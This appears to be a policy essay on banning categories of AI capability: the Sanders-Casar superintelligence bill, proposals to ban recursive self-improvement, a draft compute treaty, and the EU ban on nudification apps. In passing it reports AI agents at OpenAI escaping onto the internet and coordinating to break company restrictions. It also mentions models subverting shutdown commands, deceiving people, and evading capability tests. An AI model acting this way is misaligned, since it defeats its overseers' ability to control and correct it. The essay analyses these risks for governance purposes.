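In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss is a score for how badly it predicts. A lower loss usually means a more able model, however much compute went into it. Companies would promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

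Loss would at least reflect better algorithms as well as bigger computers. Kaplan welcomed the idea but found problems with it. Loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149.

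The gap matters because Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Developers could also change a model's loss by training it differently or reformatting the test. Kaplan's most serious objection is that a limit on loss would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The yield cap had no comparable side effect, because a laboratory could not make a 150-kiloton explosion more destructive by improving something seismometers didn't measure.

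A limit on capability itself would avoid these substitutions. Hatz observes in *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* that AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade uranium, and suggests "if-then commitments" as an alternative to limits on hardware. Under these commitments, development continues unless a test shows that a model has reached an agreed level of dangerous ability. But a test can find an ability only after somebody has built it, and may miss it if the model refuses the test's requests. Even so, once governments specify what must happen to a model that reaches the agreed level, a capability limit is very close to a category ban.

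### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress in September 2026 that would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the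 "corporate death penalty".

The bill also covers systems that fall short of superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), it lists six "precursor" characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, and would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that others include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. None of these depends on the developer's purpose, so the ban would apply equally to a company that automated AI research to cure cancer and one that did so to win a war.

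Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the definitions would outlaw the models that leading companies sell today. It quotes the bill's sponsors, who said in their press release that current models can already hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The first half of the superintelligence definition may also be close to covering existing systems. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Walker, 2026) reports that, on the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, OpenAI's president said a model the company was releasing could qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most mental work.

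Casar replied that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs. This does not really answer the objection, which is about general models rather than all AI. But the sponsors may not consider it an objection. According to their summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or making unauthorised cyberattacks, so they presumably expect some existing models to have them. It is unclear whether anyone can remove such capabilities. Hacking skill grows out of programming skill, so a developer might have to damage much of what customers pay for.

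In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, supports an AI agency and perhaps a pause lasting years. But he thinks a permanent ban by one country is too broad and would leave the United States behind, and he calls the bill naive about how hard it is to measure AI against people. He prefers Anthony Aguirre's wording, which would let companies develop more capable systems once they had shown "a capable independent authority" that they could control them. That would turn the permanent ban into a licence with a very demanding condition.

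Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill's backers include an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer, but that it is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

### Banning self-improvement, and the draft treaty

Casar has since suggested a narrower measure. In early November he posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. He told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" on this would be a priority in the next Congress and might win Republican votes. The day before his post, the non-profit evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was being used in research. Representative Ro Khanna also announced a bill to temporarily ban recursive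 AI, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

Asked how a ban on self-improvement would work, Casar referred the interviewer to the larger bill, which, according to Reason, uses the term once and never defines it. Self-improvement will be hard to define. An engineer who asks a model to fix a bug in a training program is using AI to improve AI, and so is a company that leaves thousands of agents to run its next training project unsupervised. Between these two cases, an inspector would find no single event, comparable to an explosion, that marks the start of self-improvement.

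Legislators could cap, for example, the share of research decisions that AI makes without a person's approval. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents and how the company divides its computing power. These measures are a sensible start, though for now they come from the company that would have to obey the limit. Anthropic plans to let embedded outside evaluators monitor them.

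In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, proposed a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers think OpenAI used for GPT-4, and would monitor smaller runs down to 10^22. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor.

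The draft agreement's most important feature may be its ban on research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Without the ban, the ceiling on training compute would soon stop limiting capabilities. If training became six times more efficient each year, a run of 10^24 operations would match a 10^26 run of December 2026 after about two years and seven months. After a little over four years, 16 chips could match it in 100 days, so a violator could use a cluster too small to require registration.

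The treaty therefore protects its numerical limit by restricting ideas, which are much harder for inspectors to monitor than chips. An efficient training method can fit on a page, and researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. An American law against publishing such methods would also face a constitutional challenge. In 1996, a federal court in California held that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment, in a case about a student who wanted to publish an encryption program. The treaty's ban would hinder a small secret group less than open, well-funded research teams, which probably produce most of the progress.

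### An app is easier to ban than an ability

One ban on a category of AI is already in force. "Nudification" apps turn an ordinary photograph of a real person into a fake nude image, usually without their consent. According to the European Commission, an EU ban on these apps began to apply on 2 December 2026. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and was added by an amendment to the AI Act that took effect in July. A company that breaks the Act's prohibitions can be fined up to 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

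Lawmakers gave up very little by banning these apps, because almost nobody has a legitimate need for one, and photographers and doctors have other software. The apps' makers have to advertise to find customers, so regulators can find them too. Proving a violation does not require evidence of the developer's intent, because causing the harm is the product's main function.

The same image-editing ability is much harder to regulate in a general model. In January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised images of women and children from real photographs. Grok also writes code and answers questions, so a regulator cannot treat it like an app with one function. Officials have to judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, and there is no clear threshold for deciding that. The EU could remove an application from the market, but the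 underlying capability would still be available almost everywhere.

The table applies the five conditions drawn from earlier category bans to three AI capabilities, with the apps for comparison.

| Capability | Small civilian benefit | Detectable whatever its purpose | Earlier abuse of the benign label | Compensation on offer | Way to reopen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudification apps | Yes | Mostly, because sellers need customers | Harm was the normal use | None, and little need for any | Amend the law |
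| Finding and exploiting software flaws | No, the benefit is enormous | No | Yes, intruders posed as defensive testers | Faster repairs from a shared service, perhaps | Easy to write, but defenders could fall behind meanwhile |
| Designing hazardous organisms or toxins | Small for the worst designs, large for neighbouring work | Poorly on a computer, better when someone orders DNA | Yes by states, before AI | Access to vaccines and safer design tools | Review by scientists |
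| Self-improving AI | Unknown, possibly very large | Partly, while it needs big data centres | None clearly established | A share in the benefits of permitted models | Built into a temporary ban, but a permanent one needs a new law |

Cyber capability does not meet the two conditions that seem to matter most. A ban would take defensive tools away from software maintainers who obey it, while attackers could keep using any model whose weights they had already downloaded.

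Hazardous biological design is a better candidate for a ban if lawmakers define it narrowly. Few vaccine projects need a complete new virus that spreads well between people, so banning such designs would do little harm to medicine. Outsiders cannot see a design on someone's laptop, however, so the ban would work mainly by giving prosecutors a clear offence and DNA companies a clear reason to refuse an order. The American funding policy of July 2026 does not go this far, because it mostly leaves purely computational work unrestricted.

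Self-improving AI looks most like atomic energy in 1946. Nobody has yet seen its full benefits, but many people expect them to be immense, and governments that share this expectation will be reluctant to forgo them. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reports. It is hard to think of any compensation that would persuade a leader who believes this to give up the technology.

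### Is a ban worth its costs?

The best argument for a ban starts from the difficulty of judging purpose. Suppose officials could judge AI projects far more accurately than anyone has judged biological laboratories, so that each approval carried only an independent one per cent chance of error. If they approved 100 projects, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one mistake. A mistake about a peaceful nuclear explosion meant that a weapons laboratory learned something it should not have. If an AI project produced a contagious pathogen or a system that its makers could not shut down, one mistake might cause irreversible harm.

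Judging purpose perfectly would not remove the danger either, because well-meaning developers have accidents. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites the discovery in July that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had reached the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Nobody suggests that OpenAI intended this, and a rule based on intent does not address accidents. The risk of accidents is also why biologists want nobody to make mirror bacteria.

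However, a broad ban would forbid much good work. Models that speed up research could shorten the search for medicines, and the bill's first precursor trait covers AI that greatly accelerates AI research even if the developer never lets it run unsupervised. A country that gives up a capability may also lose its best defence against others who keep it. This worry is strongest in cybersecurity and weaker for self-improving AI, since a second uncontrolled system would be unlikely to protect against the first.

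Secret state programmes are the most serious problem. Biopreparat, the hidden Soviet germ-weapons network, needed tens of thousands of staff and large factories. A hidden AI project would need far fewer people and, if algorithms keep improving, fewer chips each year. A state that suspected a rival of cheating would have a strong reason to start its own programme. Marcus worries that authoritarian governments would exploit vague tests of what counts as superhuman. The sponsors' bill directs the United States to seek agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence being developed elsewhere, but Casar wants to impose a pause at home without waiting for other countries.

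These objections seem decisive against banning cyber capability, and against one country permanently banning everything on the bill's list. They are less persuasive against a temporary, internationally agreed limit on unsupervised self-improvement. The leading projects still appear to need large data centres, so breaking the limit would take an organisation and a lot of electricity. A temporary limit would be useful if researchers used the time to learn how to control such systems. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments in genetic engineering, and most resumed them after agreeing on safety rules the following year. But that pause was voluntary, the field was small, and Soviet scientists carried on.

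### Exceptions for safety and defence

There is a reasonable case for exempting safety research from almost any proposed ban, since governments can hardly lift a ban until somebody learns how to control the technology it covers. But negotiators of the 1996 nuclear test ban rejected an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions, partly because it would have given weapons laboratories a lawful reason to design new explosives. A safety exception could likewise give AI companies a lawful reason to build the systems a ban is meant to prevent, because the most direct way to find out whether people can control a self-improving system is to build one.

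In one respect the problem is worse than it was with explosives, because AI design work can itself produce the dangerous thing. A trained model is ready to run, whereas under the Iranian proposal of 1996, a laboratory could have designed a peaceful device but would have needed other governments' votes to fire it. Safety research also often improves products. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed training from human feedback partly to make AI do what people want, and the method later helped make ChatGPT useful enough to sell.

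The exception can still be narrower than the one China wanted for explosives. Researchers can investigate many safety questions on existing models below the limit, for example by studying deception or testing monitoring methods. Lawmakers could therefore permit all safety work below the limit without asking about its purpose, and require special justification for anything above it.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest limiting the share of a company's computing power used for research on making models more capable. In their illustration, that share falls from 66 per cent to 20 per cent, with 51 per cent going to serve customers. Companies would log the chip-hours each job used, and auditors would check the totals. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could hold the error to about 6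 per cent.

The plan still needs a line between capability research and other research, and companies would have an incentive to describe their work as safety research. But a wrong label would do less damage than it would under an open exception, because a company that passes off a little capability work as safety research gains a few percentage points of compute rather than a complete exemption. Regulators could tighten the plan further by counting any mixed or doubtful project as capability research.

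A licence could limit the rest of the exception. Officials could approve a particular training run at a particular site, with a fixed compute budget and a list of people who may use the result, instead of judging whether a team is sincere. They could forbid the team to sell the model or use it for ordinary AI research. An auditor can check those terms, which resemble the equipment approvals in Section T of the 2015 Iran deal. The Sanders-Casar bill would require companies to submit plans before development. Senator Josh Hawley's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would have the Energy Department set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI, which could supply some of the technical staff that licensing needs.

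Licensing by one government will not reassure another. If the US government licenses an American company to study self-improving AI, China will see a rival approving its own project. A defence exception would make this worse, because a ministry could classify the work and remove the records that made the licence credible. The Biological Weapons Convention's permission for "protective" work shows how much a word like that can be used to justify. Kalra and colleagues advised renouncing work on mirror life even if a rival is suspected of doing it, and that approach seems better than licensing for self-improving AI.

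A joint facility would address the suspicion more directly. American and Chinese researchers could do the permitted work together on shared machines, with neither side able to remove the model alone. Any similar project elsewhere would then be a violation whatever its purpose, the same logic as in the Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946. Both countries would learn the results, so neither could use them to get ahead in secret.

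Shared knowledge is also the facility's main drawback. Either government's scientists could learn a new training method there and use it in a hidden laboratory at home, and both governments would have to trust people who know how to get around the safeguards. Companies would object to giving competitors their best methods. A more modest version might avoid some of these problems by testing models that both countries already have and publishing the results, leaving the building of more dangerous systems until later. Khanna has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which would be a more likely first step than a shared laboratory.
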